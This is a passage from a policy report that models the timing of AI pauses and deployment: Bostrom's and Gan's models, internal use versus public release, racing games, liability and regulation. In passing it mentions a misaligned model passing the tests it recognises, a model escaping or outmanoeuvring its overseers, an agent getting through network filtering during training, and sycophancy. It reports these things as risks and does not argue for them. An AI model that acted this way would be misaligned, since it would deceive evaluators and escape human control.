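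| Period | Length | Yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe | Risk at the end, as a share of the risk when the system first existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 40% or 31% |
| 2d | No end | 2% | Falls slowly |

In Phase 1, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year. At the slower rate, researchers would need about seven years of Phase 1 to reduce the risk as much as they do in the first 3.6 months of Phase 2.

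Waiting has a cost in this model because people keep dying of other causes, and because Bostrom discounts the future, by 3% a year in his main case. Another month is worthwhile only if the fall in risk outweighs this cost. By his formula without risk aversion, and with his middle values for the other quantities, waiting at the speed of period 2a makes sense while the risk is above about 3%. The cut-off is about 12% in 2b, 37% in a slow 2c and 53% in 2d. A system that starts with a 50% risk is down to 26% at the end of 2b, so the best plan is to launch it then. (Bostrom can accept such a risk because he counts only people alive now, who would otherwise die within decades.)

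Bostrom tried eight scenarios with seven initial risks each. The best pause was zero in 12 of the 56 cases, including every case with an initial risk of 1%. In 32 of the other 44, it was 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, and so ended exactly when one of his assumed periods gives way to the next. Nobody has measured how long these periods would last, so the pause lengths reflect little more than his assumptions. The general advice to stop waiting once progress slows is more believable.

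If developers could also speed up Phase 1, many of the best plans would involve doing so. Suppose the system is five years away and the initial risk is 20%. With slow progress in Phase 1, the best plan is to build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years, launching it 3.7 years early. At an initial risk of 80%, it is better to use the full five years and then wait another 2.2 years.

One reader of Bostrom's paper compared this plan to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. The plan depends on somebody being able to pause. Bostrom notes that a leading developer can pause alone only until a competitor catches up, and that the current lead is a few months. He also allows for the world becoming more dangerous once such systems are possible. In one scenario, with the system already built and an initial risk of 20%, doubling the death rate cuts the best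 pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. But he assumes that the system itself can't cause the catastrophe until somebody launches it, which is a big assumption that favours pausing late.

### A plan that responds to tests

In that model, safety work lowers the risk, but the developer learns nothing from it about the initial risk. Bostrom's extension adds tests. The initial risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the developer considers all seven equally likely. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

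Suppose the system already exists. The average risk starts at 50% and falls to 40% by the first test, about ten weeks later. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the developer's estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. One test therefore can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but repeated failures identify the worst systems fairly well.

The best plan is then a policy, a rule for whether to launch or keep waiting, given the time elapsed and the results so far. Bostrom computed the best policy for each scenario and compared it with the best fixed pause for a developer who has the same initial uncertainty but no tests. The table gives four of the eight comparisons, with launch times counted from the moment the system exists.

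| When the system exists, and yearly fall in risk in period 2c | Average launch, without and with tests | Average risk at launch, without and with tests | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, 5% | 3.90 and 5.05 years | 22.9% and 20.6% | 3.58% |
| Now, 10% | 6.30 and 4.23 years | 15.4% and 16.9% | 2.95% |
| In 5 years, 10% | 1.50 and 3.03 years | 15.1% and 11.5% | 1.71% |
| In 20 years, 10% | 0.30 and 0.25 years | 4.2% and 4.2% | 0.06% |

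Testing raised expected value in all eight scenarios, delaying the average launch in four and bringing it forward in the other four. In the second row, the developer launches two years sooner on average, at a slightly higher risk, but still does better overall because it no longer has to hold back every system for as long as the bad ones need.

The averages don't show most of the difference that tests make. In the first row, the developer without tests waits 3.9 years whatever the system is like. With tests, it waits an average of 1.4 years if the initial risk was 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

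The gains are small partly because tests are rare. In the first row's scenario, the developer runs two tests in the first 1.3 years and a third about five months later. Once progress slows to 2% a year, the tests are 11 years apart. A real developer would test far more often, so these percentages probably understate what good tests could add.

They may also overstate it. A system certain to cause a catastrophe fails all of Bostrom's tests, but a misaligned model that recognises tests might pass them. The developer would then launch it early because of its results, perhaps earlier than it would have with a fixed pause.

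### Gan's case for pausing earlier

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, drops the assumption that a system is harmless while people study it. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans, who modelled the adoption of AI, are different economists.) A laboratory divides its growing computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. It faces two kinds of danger. *State hazard* comes from operating a model, and accumulates for as long as the model runs. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and depends on how far the laboratory advances but not on how fast. The total danger per month is

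(h + k × pace) × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both kinds of danger.

A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can therefore increase the total risk, because the laboratory takes the same steps but spends longer at each level. In Gan's scenario, limiting research on stronger models to 7.7% of computing power extends development from 18 months to 30 and, if safety research is useless, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

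The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. A regulator promises to keep the risk from each of three companies below a ceiling of about 1.6% a month. To stop a rival from taking the lead, it also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the danger from operating the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to safety, so the research takes at least 17.2 months (calculated from unrounded figures).

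The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. That may not be enough, because the laboratory also has to develop the models in that time, and nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can fulfill both promises.

In one plan, the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety for a year, then does the development it would have done at full speed. Because computing power doubles every six months, this development now takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. Customers get nothing for 30 months. The plan works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% for full speed in the main scenario.

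These figures rest on judgments made for a scenario, and nobody has measured any of them. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gave them "for the sake of example". It also gave a figure of 40% for the risk under good regulation. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from that 40% by also assuming that the regulation is equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start.

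To compare earlier and later pauses, Gan values a short pause, per month, at

knowledge gained per month × danger still ahead − monthly danger of operating the current model.

The first part resembles the calculation in the opening table, where evidence was worth more when more of the loss was still avoidable. The second part is new. At the start, the model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger is still ahead, so a pause is worth a lot. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. At the usual level of safety research, the value of a pause reaches zero at month 15.9 of the 18. After that, too little danger lies ahead for new knowledge to make up for the risk of operating a very dangerous model during the pause.

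The result could change if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if early knowledge stops applying to later models. Gan tested both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which the computing power for developing stronger models goes to safety research instead.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Share of early knowledge that still protects the final model | Best month to start | Fall in the chance of catastrophe, starting at once | Fall, starting in the best month |
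|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| The same | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting is noticeably better only in the last row, and even there it adds just three points.

Three differences from Gan's model explain why Bostrom's favours a late pause. First, Bostrom's windfall is much larger. A fall of 70% a year is about 23 times as fast as one of 5%, measured as rates of decay, whereas Gan's productivity only triples. Second, Bostrom's finished system is harmless until launch, while Gan's models are dangerous to operate. Third, early delay causes deaths in Bostrom's model, while Gan's regulator has a fixed year to use. Better estimates of the first two differences would do more to settle the question than a more elaborate model.

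The AI Futures Project sides with Bostrom on timing. It thinks slowing down matters most late in the process, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. Yet its example figures mostly favour an early pause when used in Gan's model. The laboratory in that model keeps operating its newest AI system during the pause, whereas the AI Futures Project wants companies to withdraw a system that they have caught doing something clearly misaligned. A late pause does less harm if the dangerous system is switched off, although researchers then lose its help.

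Gan's regulator also commits to a rule in advance and never revises it. A real regulator could use the first months of an early pause to find out how productive safety research is. Gan concludes that measuring this, and how well safety knowledge carries over to stronger models, would make the two promises practical. Measuring them will be hard because nobody can count catastrophes that haven't happened, so researchers would have to work from lesser failures.

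### Internal use or public release

Bostrom treats deployment as a single launch, and Gan doesn't distinguish a company's own use of a model from its customers' use. For a real pause, this distinction may matter more than how many months it lasts.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the decisive moment is when a company lets a model automate AI research. A misaligned model could then choose its successor's goals. Once the successor is capable of taking over, delaying its public release probably won't work. It might appear safe, outmanoeuvre the people who want to delay it, or escape, and competition would push the company to release it anyway. With the numbers in the opening table, perfect evidence is worth 0.54 just before internal use but only 0.18 just before public release, because by then most of the harm can no longer be prevented.

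Delaying only the release also gives up evidence. Fewer outside researchers can study the model, and the public and governments learn less about what AI can do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies often fix problems in public products once outsiders can see them, but don't face that pressure with internal models. The post tentatively advises against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use.

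Companies may keep models capable of AI research internal. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) who gave a clear opinion on this, half expected companies to do so, and only 20% expected public release. One participant thought companies would use their best models to train cheaper ones and sell those. Public use would then produce evidence about the cheaper models, which might not carry over to the internal ones.

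*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces the danger of misuse by criminals and terrorists in the short term. It is less sure about the effect over several years, because defenders also need access to strong models, and a society that has seen only weak ones may be unprepared for a sudden jump in capability. A company could therefore be right to hold back a model because of misuse, even if the delay provides little evidence about alignment. But it shouldn't count the delay as protection against a misaligned model that is already doing the company's research.

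Public release also speeds up rivals' research, which the post describes as plausibly the biggest downside of releasing a model. Other companies can use the model for their own AI research or train on its outputs. This shortens the leader's lead and leaves less time for a later pause. Blocking such uses might help, and Anthropic has begun trying to do so.

The most important reply, as far as evidence is concerned, is that internal use helps a company judge alignment. Both Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's long-running model showed their worst behaviour only once staff were using them. A company that banned all internal use would lose its best source of evidence before release. The post gives this reply some weight, but recommends trying models in less critical settings before using them for AI research. That seems right, and staff could start by using a new model for office work or ordinary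 software. But some of the worst behaviour appeared in long, difficult tasks, so a few weeks of easy work might not reveal much.

This argument calls for a separate decision before a model works on its successors. OpenAI's two reviews don't quite match it, since they come before staff use and before release. The AI Futures Project has proposed a rule with a similar effect, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The public would then probably get each model before it started on AI research, and public use would provide early evidence for deciding whether to let it start.

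The rule would require auditors to decide which activities count as AI research. It also slows progress most near the end, when the models are most dangerous to operate. In Gan's scenario, a longer lag of 21 months raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 points if safety research achieves nothing. But Gan's model leaves out the benefit of what people would learn from public use, which is a large part of the case for the rule.

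### When training is the irreversible step

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, argues for an even earlier decision in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A company can end the risks of internal or public use by stopping that use, but stopping a training run doesn't protect the existing weights from theft. Deleting them would come too late if somebody had already made a copy, and few companies would destroy an expensive model on weak evidence.

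Training can carry many of the same dangers as use. During reinforcement learning, a model may run code and use tools for months before it is finished. The agent that got through OpenAI's network filtering in September 2026 was still in training. For a model with that kind of access, part of the loss that the opening table assigns to internal use belongs under training.

Training is the main commitment only if the model could do great harm without its developer's cooperation. If thieves could do little harm with the weights and the model couldn't escape, the developer can train it, study it and then decide whether to go ahead. If the weights alone would be enough for a disaster, the developer has to decide before training, when it has no model to test.

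The developer can still gather some evidence. Tests of its security may be more useful than the record of earlier models or experiments on small ones. The developer can hire people to try to steal an existing model's weights, or let an existing model try to break out of the training environment. These tests show how much of the loss would arise once the weights exist, but not whether the next model will be aligned. The results carry over fairly well because the same defences will protect the next model, though a stronger model may still find a gap that a weaker one missed.

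The AI Futures Project would have outside assessors, with the same access as employees, estimate each company's risk over a coming period. It argues that looking back at past accidents is no use when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable. Companies might also need a plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than they expected. The project's example of a risk limit is a 1% existential risk per month, which it calls enormously high. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The aviation limit is also much easier to check, because assessors of AI companies would be judging the risk of something that has never happened, under pressure from the companies to find little risk.

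Pausing partway through training would give researchers more evidence. In Gan's model, dividing an advance into smaller steps doesn't by itself reduce the total hazard from those steps. Suppose an advance carries a total hazard of 0.2, which means an 18% chance of catastrophe. Splitting it into two half-steps of 0.1 leaves the total unchanged. If researchers learn enough from the intermediate model to halve the hazard of the second half-step, the total falls to 0.15, or a 14% chance. The pause is then worthwhile as long as keeping the intermediate model in operation adds less than 0.05 to the total.

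## How do rivals and private interests change what evidence is worth?

So far, this report has assumed a single decision-maker who holds the evidence, takes the whole gain and bears the whole loss. Real developers have competitors, and much of the harm from a misaligned model would fall on people outside the company. Competition can make evidence worthless or even harmful, and a developer that bears only part of the loss has too little reason to look for evidence.

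### When knowing more leaves a player worse off

Good's theorem that free evidence never hurts assumes that gathering evidence doesn't change the facts. This assumption may fail among rivals, because a rival can react to the evidence-gathering. Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, shows that players may therefore put a negative value on free information. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) notes that in games where moving first is an advantage, the second player loses by seeing the first player's move.

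Suppose two companies sell the same product at a price of 12 minus the total number of units they make, and production costs nothing. If neither can see the other's choice, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose the second company will see the first one's output before choosing its own, and the first company knows this. The first makes 6 units and earns 18. The second company's best response is to make 3 units and earn 9, so having more information leaves it 7 worse off.

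Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that this compares two different games. If the second company had looked in secret, the first would still have made 4 units and the second would have lost nothing. He proved that when both situations are part of one larger game, a player who alone becomes better informed can't end up worse off. The loss comes from the rival knowing that the player is better informed. An AI company that secretly tests its own model is safe from this effect, but it might lose from a test that its rivals know about.

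Information can also help everyone. *Positive value of information in games* (2003) describes a class of games in which it does, roughly those where one outcome is best for all players. Rivals who fear the same catastrophe share some interests, but they still disagree about who should win.

### What racers know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a small model of a race between teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s builds the first AI. The AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is the *enmity* between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them. If μ is large, capability matters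 more for winning the race than cutting corners on safety.

If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the safety level. But the cut also adds ε to the risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(2e), or at full safety if μ/(2e) is more than 1.

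If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble and strong ones don't need to. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e. With any more safety than that, the other team could profitably undercut it. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
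|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Risk here is never higher when teams have no information than when they have some. Either private or public information can be the more dangerous. With private information, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, so both teams must be weak. With public information, the teams only have to be close in strength, and as μ grows, this becomes more likely than both being weak. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams, the three risks in the second row become 60%, 67% and 67%.

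In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. A team's probability of winning rises smoothly with its lead, and a "decisiveness" parameter m sets how fast. When m is low, cutting corners gains little, so teams take few risks. Public information is then safer than private information, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard. Public information is riskier only when m is high. In their main illustration, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the switch comes at m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Above that point the difference may be small. In the extreme case where the better score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49.5% for both kinds of information.

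Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a case where the losing side's work adds to the danger, as it would if both sides were running risky models. Each side's own care then protects it less, so each side takes less care. With an enmity of 0.9 and equal contributions to the danger, safety in the no-information case can fall by 45%.

Two historical cases illustrate the theory. In the 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which was visible to everyone, the United States responded with its own satellite within four months. These cases show that beliefs about a rival change how hard a country competes. They are weaker evidence about whether countries skimp on safety, because the main danger of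 the missile race came from the missiles themselves.

These models concern information about *capability*. They give no reason to hide evidence about alignment, but the two kinds of information are hard to separate. When OpenAI explained its August 2026 pause, it also let rivals know how capable Astra might be. According to the model, a rival close behind might have sped up in response, while a distant one might have slowed down.

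### Deploying at an expected loss

The previous section treated a rival's progress as a deadline for pausing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks what happens to the value of waiting when each side fears that the other will go first. Two identical, risk-neutral players are racing to deploy a decisive AI system. The first to deploy pays I and gains V if the system is aligned. The other gets a share S of the prize, which Tan takes to be about zero. If the system is misaligned, both lose D. After τ years of safety research, the probability of alignment is

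π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and λ is the *safety learning rate*. With S at zero, the leader can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower can expect −(1 − π)D. The difference is

πV − I.

If a player is sure that somebody is about to deploy, the size of the disaster, D, doesn't affect the choice between leading and following, because the player will suffer the disaster either way.

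With V = 1, D = 20 and I = 0.05, a player without a rival would need a 95.5% probability of alignment to break even. In the race, 5% is enough for a player to deploy. If λ is 0.5 a year, safety research takes 6.2 years to reach 95.5% and about five weeks to reach 5%. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". At a probability of 90%, the leader expects −1.15 and the follower −2.00, so both rush to deploy although each expects a loss. A larger D widens the region because it raises the upper threshold without changing the lower one.

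Evidence loses most of its worth in such a race. At a prior of 0.97, the 0.5/0.1 test was worth 0.203 to a single developer. A flag lowers the probability of alignment to about 0.87, still far above 5%, so neither racer would change course. Tan likewise concludes that "warning shots", limited disasters that alert people to the danger, won't slow the race unless they lead somebody to change the payoffs.

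Bad news about AI's dangers can even speed up the race to deploy. Suppose the prize for winning is 1, the loss from misalignment is 20, and each player thinks its own system is five percentage points more likely to be aligned than its rival's. Each then expects going first to save 0.05 × 20 = 1, as much as the whole prize. This "saviour premium" grows as both players come to believe AI is more dangerous. They can't both be right about whose system is safer, so a test that compared the two could be worth a lot, because a player who learned that its rival's system was safer would have a reason to let the rival win. Each player also has a reason to share safety research, since raising the rival's probability of alignment by five points is worth 1 to a player who expects to lose.

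This result depends heavily on each player expecting the other to deploy if it waits. If both wait, each gets 0, which is better than −1.15, so a player who trusted its rival to wait would wait too. With these payoffs, mutual restraint is just as stable as the race. Tan's thresholds compare leading with following and leave out mutual restraint. He notes that cooperation is stable in a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first, but replies that their players choose before the race has started. Whether real companies still have that choice is an empirical question. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August 2026 while Anthropic carried on, which suggests OpenAI didn't expect to lose everything by coming second.

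Sharing the prize could also bring the race back to what is best for both players together. By Tan's formula, the follower would have to receive about 49% of the prize when the probability of alignment is 90%, so a modest promise to share profits would achieve little.

The cancellation also requires each player to lose the same amount whoever deploys, which may be true of extinction. After a smaller disaster, the company responsible would face lawsuits and lose customers, but its rival would not, and those losses don't cancel. Tan would add to these losses by making developers post collateral, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The ideal sum is 2D, though he concedes that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe. For survivable disasters, even a smaller sum would raise the threshold.

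Checking on rivals helps at first, because a leader that can verify its rival is years away from deploying has time to be careful. But a rival that sees the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### A developer that bears a quarter of the loss

A developer without rivals can still undervalue evidence. Suppose it keeps the whole gain of 1 but bears only 5 of the loss of 20. Its deployment threshold is 5/6, or 0.833, while society's remains 0.952. The table shows what the 0.5/0.1 test is worth to this developer and the expected value for society under different arrangements.

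| Prior | Worth of the test to the developer | Society, if the developer decides without the test | Society, if the developer decides with the test | Society, if a regulator decides with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0 | +0.37 | +0.37 | +0.573 |
| 0.93 | 0.082 | −0.47 | +0.137 | +0.137 |
| 0.90 | 0.160 | −1.10 | −0.19 | 0 |

At 0.97, the test is worth 0.203 to society but nothing to the developer, because the developer would deploy even if the test flagged the model. A law requiring the test would therefore change nothing unless somebody also had the power to hold the model back.

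At 0.93, the developer would pay at most 0.082 for a test that improves society's position by 0.607, so it may well not buy the test. A requirement to test would be enough, because the developer would act on a flag.

A test that is useless to a careful decision-maker can be very valuable when a less careful one decides, as in the last row. A regulator would hold the model back whatever the test showed, so it would have no use for the test. But if the developer decides, getting it to run the test is worth 0.91 to everyone combined.

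A developer that bears only part of the harm from deploying a misaligned model will also wait less for evidence. If the probability that the model is aligned is 0.97, perfect evidence justifies losing up to 62% of the benefit to delay when the developer bears all of the harm, but only 15% when it bears a quarter.

These figures assume that the developer captures the entire gain. If three-quarters of the gain went to users, the developer's gain and loss would both be a quarter of society's, and the two would have the same threshold. So a company that bears part of the harm will accept more risk than society would only if its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit. That may not be true for an ordinary product fault, but it almost certainly is for a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

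### Liability, mandatory tests and approval

The textbook remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm it causes. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines when this works. In its model, a developer can release an AI product to everyone at once or try it on some users first, then expand or withdraw it later. A bigger trial is more likely to reveal harm. An unregulated developer runs trials, but on too many people, and withdraws too few harmful products, because it ignores most of the harm to outsiders.

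Charging the developer for all the harm it causes solves the problem if the developer and society agree about the risks, but fails if the developer is more optimistic than society. Suppose, with the base numbers, that the developer must pay the full 20 and puts the probability that its method works at 0.97, while society puts it at 0.93. The developer expects a gain of 0.37 and deploys, although society expects a loss of 0.47. A tax set in advance could correct for this only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be worried. Limited liability is a further problem, since a company that can pay no more than 5 again bears only a quarter of the loss, even if the law holds it liable for all of it.

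Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the best policy has two stages. The regulator first either permits full release or limits it to a trial of a chosen size, and then uses the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the product. Nobody needs to know what the developer believes. If a release can't be reversed, the trial loses its purpose, and the regulator should either allow the product or forbid it.

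Guerreiro and colleagues have changed their advice along with their model. In the December 2023 version, they found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough alone, but that testing combined with liability came close to the ideal when tests were cheap. Both versions recommend mandatory testing, which is some reason to trust that part more. In the newer version, they also judge every outcome by society's beliefs, so the regulator is never too pessimistic. If the developer's 0.97 were the better estimate, a regulator that held back the AI model would lose an expected 0.37.

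### A firm that knows more than its regulator

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule with the best worst-case result when a regulator doesn't know what a firm will learn or how fast. In their model, the firm learns privately about a technology's dangers while developing it, and can stop development but not reverse it. The best rule is a fixed fee for taking part plus a hard limit on how far the firm may go.

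Below the limit, the firm pays no extra tax for going further, so the tax doesn't distort how it responds to its own evidence. As in the same economists' later model of speed limits, the regulator would agree with any decision to stop but not with every decision to continue, so the limit is necessary. Koh and Sanguanmoo worry about "weak optimism", where the firm is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same belief, would stop. The developer that bears a quarter of the loss is in this position when the probability of alignment is between 0.833 and 0.952.

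In the worst kind of learning for a regulator, which is also realistic, a disaster may reveal the danger, but as long as none happens, the firm becomes just optimistic enough to continue. In some versions of the model, the regulator's losses can then be unlimited if there is no regulation, or if a tax rises steadily as the technology advances. Liability narrows the gap between the firm and the regulator but doesn't close it, because harm may appear late, be hard to prove or exceed what the firm can pay.

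A hard limit also stops firms with excellent private evidence of safety, because the regulator can't tell them apart from firms that are only weakly optimistic. The regulator can remedy this by learning for itself and adjusting the limit accordingly. Evidence that the regulator can check directly therefore has extra value, because it lets safe firms go further.

### Why developers might look for evidence anyway

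Developers have their own reasons to test. Customers pay less for a product that may harm them. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the price falls by the full expected harm, so the developer bears the entire loss to its customers even if no law requires it to. Insurers have also tried to exclude AI from corporate policies, which leaves more of the risk with the companies that create it.

Developers have also held models back voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their work, many people found it implausible that firms would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, its limited release of Claude Mythos, though the company's main concern was hacking rather than alignment. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of the model's behaviour.

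Private incentives don't have to be perfect, either. At a prior of 0.97, the 0.5/0.1 test is worth something to a developer that bears more than about 32% of the loss. Severe enough reputational damage from an accident might well raise the developer's share from a quarter to a third.

But customers have to notice the harm. Users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and a company that had watched only its sales would have kept it. Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of outsiders such as Hugging Face. Private incentives also weaken relative to the harm as the possible disaster grows. A company that can lose at most 5 bears a quarter of a loss of 20 but only a twentieth of a loss of 100. With the larger loss, society's threshold for deploying rises from 0.952 to 0.990, while the company's stays at 0.833.

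## Should expected value decide when a mistake cannot be undone?

Every deployment threshold so far depends on two inputs, the probability that the alignment method works and the ratio of the loss to the gain. Nobody can measure that probability for a model that doesn't exist yet. The ratio depends partly on whose lives count, so two people who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about releasing it. Some philosophers and regulators therefore prefer other rules for gambles that can't be undone.

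### A probability that nobody has measured

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put a probability on each outcome, from uncertainty, where they can't. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no sound basis for choosing. Economists in the tradition of Leonard Savage and Milton Friedman answer that people's choices reveal their probabilities. By that reasoning, with the base numbers, a developer that releases a model acts as though the probability of alignment were above 0.952. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors, but this would be no reason to trust those probabilities.

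A developer may not need an exact probability that a model is aligned. If every probability in the range it can defend is above the threshold, it should deploy, and if every one is below, it should hold back. Expected value doesn't settle the decision when the range includes the threshold. With a probability anywhere from 0.93 to 0.98, for example, the expected value of deploying runs from −0.47 to +0.58. One old suggestion is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but the answer then depends on how they are listed. The probability of alignment is one half if the list is "aligned" and "misaligned", but one third if it is "aligned", "openly misaligned" and "covertly misaligned".

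### Whose lives count

Bostrom begins his analysis of superintelligence with a choice between launching it now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. An aligned superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and a misaligned one would kill everyone at once. If x is the probability of that disaster, launching gives people more years on average when

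(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. In the terms of the two-state model, the gain is 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so the deployment threshold is only 0.029.

That figure depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years and on comparing a launch with never launching. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Launching now can also be better than never launching but worse than launching later. At a 50% risk, launching today gives people 700 years on average. Waiting ten years for the risk to fall to 25% gives them about 827, even though a fifth of them die in the meantime. For this reason, waiting is often the best choice in Bostrom's own timing models.

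Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* cites Bostrom's earlier argument that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the single-minded focus on living people in Bostrom's new paper very uncharacteristic of him. Bostrom explains that he planned to include the impersonal analysis but left it out for length, and he warns readers against fixating on the specific numbers.

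Counting future people doesn't by itself lower the highest acceptable risk. If the choice is now or never, and success would lengthen every later life in the same proportion, the gain and the loss grow together and the limit stays at 97%. The limit drops if later generations could have the same long lives from a safe launch after everyone now alive has died. Launching today then wouldn't benefit those generations, and it could prevent them from ever living. If n future people count for each person alive now, the highest acceptable risk is 97% divided by (1 + n).

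| Who counts, and what happens otherwise | Gain (years) | Loss (years) | Deployment threshold | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living people, no launch ever | 1,360 | 40 | 0.029 | 97% |
| The same, with future years discounted at 3% a year | 14.4 | 18.2 | 0.558 | 44% |
| Living people and one future person for each, safe launch later | 1,360 | 1,440 | 0.514 | 49% |
| Living people and 100 future people for each, safe launch later | 1,360 | 140,040 | 0.990 | 0.96% |

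No alignment test can settle a disagreement of this size. At a prior of 0.90, someone with a threshold of 0.029 should launch despite a flag, unless a misaligned system was about 300 times as likely as an aligned one to raise it. Someone with a threshold of 0.990 should refuse to launch at that prior even without a flag.

The last two rows assume that a later launch is certain to be safe and that humanity survives until then, which makes waiting look better than it is. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives less extreme figures, and finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. Better safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk if they encourage such actors to launch sooner.

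### Rules that put the worst case first

The simplest alternative is *maximin*, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the two-state model, the worst outcome of deploying is −20 and that of holding back is 0, so the developer holds back, even if the method is 99.99% likely to work. A clean test result doesn't change this if the test sometimes misses a misaligned model, because the worst outcome is still −20. Recovering half the loss doesn't change it either, since −10 is also worse than 0.

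Critics consider the maximin rule far too cautious. Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that it leads to absurd decisions and that people should maximise expected utility instead. Sunstein illustrates the objection with a choice between two gambles. The first offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of something terrible. The second has only very bad outcomes, all just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second. But Sunstein thinks this example doesn't refute the rule's defenders, because it gives probabilities and they recommend maximin only when probabilities are unknown.

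Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. In Sunstein's account, the philosopher John Rawls reserved it for cases where probabilities are missing or very unreliable, the chooser cares little for gains beyond what the rule guarantees, and the other options have outcomes that nobody could accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. For AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein expects that avoiding every worst case would give up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The rule also gives no clear answer if holding back has a catastrophic worst case of its own, such as a rival's less careful launch.

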